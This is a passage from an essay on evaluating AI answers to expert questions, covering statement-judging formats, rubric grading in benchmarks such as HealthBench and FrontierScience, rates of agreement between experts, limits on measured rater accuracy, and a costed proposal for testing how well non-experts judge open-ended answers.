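The biology students who judged each statement separately used a format between multiple choice and free-form answers. The Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virus laboratories, has a version in this format. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each question has four to ten statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for judging all of them correctly. Experts score 21.1%, and Beam, the language model the report describes, scores 52%.

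The experts scored 21.1%, whereas blind guessing would give about 6% on questions with four statements and 0.1% on questions with ten. If errors were independent, a score of 21.1% would mean judging 68% of statements correctly with four per question, or 86% with ten. The experts may therefore have judged most statements correctly while failing most questions.

This format removes the guarantee that exactly one statement is true, so it is closer to a rater's task. Verdicts on single statements would also provide hit and false acceptance rates, if the test's publishers released them. But the test-taker can still see from the statements what is in dispute, and none comes with a page of argument in its favour.

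### Rubrics for long answers

When an answer is several pages long, developers often replace the reference answer with a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. HealthBench (2025) uses rubrics to grade models' replies in 5,000 conversations about health. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a comparable Chinese benchmark, reports that HealthBench has 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and GPT-4.1, a language model, checks which criteria a reply meets.

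Rubrics can give credit for the explanation as well as the final answer. A rubric for the enzyme question might give 3 points for calculating 8 nM, 4 for stating that another 20 nM is bound to the enzyme, and 3 for the total of 28 nM. The wrong answer from the invented example would get 3 points. The answer that added 20 nM for impurities would get 6, even though its total is correct.

OpenAI's *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses ten-point rubrics of this kind for its research questions, with 7 points counting as success. The researchers designed each question to take a scientist at least three to five hours. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 25% of them, compared with 77% of a separate set of olympiad problems with short answers. The research questions are harder as well as more open, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of format alone. The team also reviewed the research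 questions more than the olympiad problems, partly because it considers rubrics a newer and less precise way of grading.

A rubric, like a reference answer, supplies much of the expertise that a rater would otherwise need. Someone who knows no chemistry could check whether an answer mentions 20 nM of bound inhibitor, because a specialist has already done the harder work of deciding that it should. In *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), specialists in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, which included writing the question, listing 15 to 60 criteria and grading three answers. Reviewers still sent back 41% of the criteria for improvement at some stage. A rubric also covers only what its writers thought of, so an unforeseen mistake may not lower an answer's score.

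### How often experts agree

When a question has no single right answer, researchers measure everyone else's judgements against those of experts. How well this works depends on how often the experts agree, and recent figures for that agreement vary widely.

Agreement is highest when experts only check an answer against a specific criterion. On a sample of 1,127 such checks in the ProfBench data, Fleiss' κ, an agreement statistic interpreted like Scott's π, was 0.91. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), ten doctoral-level annotators decided whether long reports stated required pieces of knowledge, and their agreement was 0.84. They were told not to fill gaps in a report from their own knowledge.

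Experts can do badly even at checking whether an answer states a given claim. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), a test of AI answers to science questions, experts reached only 0.53 on this task, below the minimum of 0.80 that the evaluators had set in advance.

Physicians judging HealthBench replies often had to decide something broader, such as whether a reply was suitably cautious. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The physicians said yes 77% of the time. Two physicians answering at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases, so the chance-corrected agreement is a little under 0.4.

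| Source | What the experts judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, *ProfBench* | Whether an answer meets a specific criterion | 0.91 |
| *DRBench Pro* | Whether a report states a required point | 0.84 |
| *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* | Whether an answer states a given claim | 0.53 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Whether a reply meets a medical criterion | Just under 0.4 |

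The statistics differ slightly in how they allow for chance, so small differences between the rows mean little.

Overall scores are even harder to agree on. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), people wrote their own rubrics for business answers and graded with them, and only 47% of pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other. Agreement also varies with the type of question, even among the same experts. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts assessing papers on microbes and cancer each gave a different answer on 7.7% of multiple-choice items and 19.8% of items with a rating scale. Only 96 judgements used the scale, though, and a scale with more points leaves more room to differ.

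Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the causes of the physicians' disagreement. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between the criteria they were applying explained 15.8%. Nearly all the rest depended on the particular case. Disagreement was 28% when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, and 13% when it was clear, even when the medicine itself was uncertain. Better-written questions could therefore prevent some of the disagreement, though information gaps explained only about 3% of the variation in it. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of the rest comes from individual physicians being inconsistent. The paper cites a study in which pathologists repeated their own diagnosis of borderline breast biopsies only 53% of the time.

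### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Disagreement among experts limits how accurate any rater can appear. Suppose that each case has a right verdict, that an expert finds it with probability e, and that a rater finds it with probability a, with independent errors. The rater then agrees with the expert's label at a rate of

a × e + (1 − a) × (1 − e).

Two equally good experts who agree 77.5% of the time, as the physicians did, would each be right about 87% of the time. A perfect rater would therefore agree with one expert's labels only about 87% of the time, and a rater as good as the expert would appear only 77.5% accurate against those labels.

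Errors in the labels also shrink the measured gap between raters. Signal detection theory predicted that non-experts who score 34% on GPQA would judge 56% of single answers correctly, and experts 75%. Scored against labels that are 87% accurate, the two groups would get about 54% and 69%, so the gap would shrink by a quarter. Labeling by majority vote of three experts would raise label accuracy to 95%, but only if the experts err independently. If all three lack the same piece of information about a patient, a vote won't help.

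All of this assumes that a right verdict exists. If experts disagree because they value different things, such as caution and brevity in medical advice, a rater who agrees with one group will seem wrong to the other. The percentage then reflects which group the rater agrees with as much as how well the rater judges.

### A direct test of raters

Researchers could directly test whether multiple-choice scores show how well people judge open-ended answers by giving the same people expert questions in several forms. The questions would come from the wider GPQA set, because Diamond excludes questions that earlier non-experts answered well. If the wider set's questions passed the check for free-form use as often as Diamond's did, about 285 of the 448 would remain, more than the 144 the test needs.

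Sixty non-experts would each work on 48 questions outside their field, with web access and half an hour per question. Each person would see a question only once, in a form chosen at random for them.

| Questions per person | What the rater sees | Task | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | The question and four options | Pick one | The usual multiple-choice score |
| 16 | The question and one short answer | Accept or reject | The effect of removing the alternatives |
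| 16 | The question and one answer with its explanation | Accept or reject | The effect of the explanation |

Several language models would write the answers without seeing the options, so that their wrong answers are mistakes models really make. Some of the short wrong answers should be GPQA's original distractors. Otherwise, a difference between picking an option and accepting an answer could arise just because the models' mistakes are more or less tempting than the distractors.

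Two specialists would check every answer and explanation against the reference answer, and a third would settle any disagreements. Answers that are partly right, or right for bad reasons, would form a separate group that counts towards neither rate. Half of the remaining answers would be right and half wrong. Raters would know that some were wrong but not how many, and they would earn the same for accepting a right answer as for rejecting a wrong one.

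For each form with a single answer, the researchers would report the shares of right and wrong answers that raters accept, and use them to calculate sensitivity and the acceptance threshold. They would compare that sensitivity with the one implied by the same raters' multiple-choice scores. Raters would also say how confident they are and, when they reject an answer, where it goes wrong. A rater can reject a wrong answer by luck, for example by rejecting 8 nM in the enzyme question because "the Cheng–Prusoff relation isn't real".

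Twenty experts would do half as many questions, in their own fields. If the experts were left out, every rater might score close to chance, and the test could not show whether people who do better on multiple-choice questions are also better at judging open-ended answers.

### Costs and weak points

The non-experts would need 1,440 hours and the experts 240. The specialists who checked the Hard2Verify solutions took about two and a half hours per solution. Checking 288 answers (one right and one wrong for each question) at that rate would take another 720 hours. The total is 2,400 hours, or $120,000 at an assumed average of $50 an hour. A company that trains frontier models could easily afford this, although it is expensive for a psychology experiment.

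For that money, the researchers could measure non-experts' threshold well. The group would judge 480 wrong answers with explanations, so the standard error of the false acceptance rate would be about 2.3 percentage points, or a little over 3 after a rough allowance for repeated judgements by the same people. Either error is easily small enough to distinguish a group that accepts 44% of wrong answers from one that accepts 80%.

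Differences in sensitivity are harder to detect. With the same allowance, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 between picking an option and judging an explained answer. Non-experts with a score of 34% have a predicted sensitivity of only 0.32, so the test could miss even a complete loss of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Experts' sensitivity could fall further, but a group of 20 is small. The test also couldn't measure any one person precisely, because each non-expert would judge only eight wrong answers with explanations. Reducing the standard error for one person to 7 points would take about 50 wrong answers, and judging those plus as many right ones would take 50 hours.

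Raters might also be stricter than in ordinary work because half of the answers are wrong. A second round with 90% of the answers right would show whether they are less strict when errors are rare. But if 60 people each judged 16 explained answers, they would see only 96 wrong ones in total, so this round would need many more participants to be equally precise.

A rater with web access who searches for the text of a Diamond question might find the reference answer, because Chandak and colleagues published the answers with their free-form questions. Researchers could reword the questions, as Recchia and colleagues did for their law and surgery questions, but they would then have to check again that each has one answer. It is also difficult to keep raters from using AI when search engines display AI-written answers above their results.

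The strongest models make few mistakes on these questions even without options, so many of the wrong answers would have to come from weaker models, whose errors may be easier to spot. The test would also still be limited to questions with one short answer that specialists agree on. Researchers could run a similar test on research plans or medical advice, but specialists would disagree more often about which answers to accept, so the raters' maximum measured accuracy would be lower.
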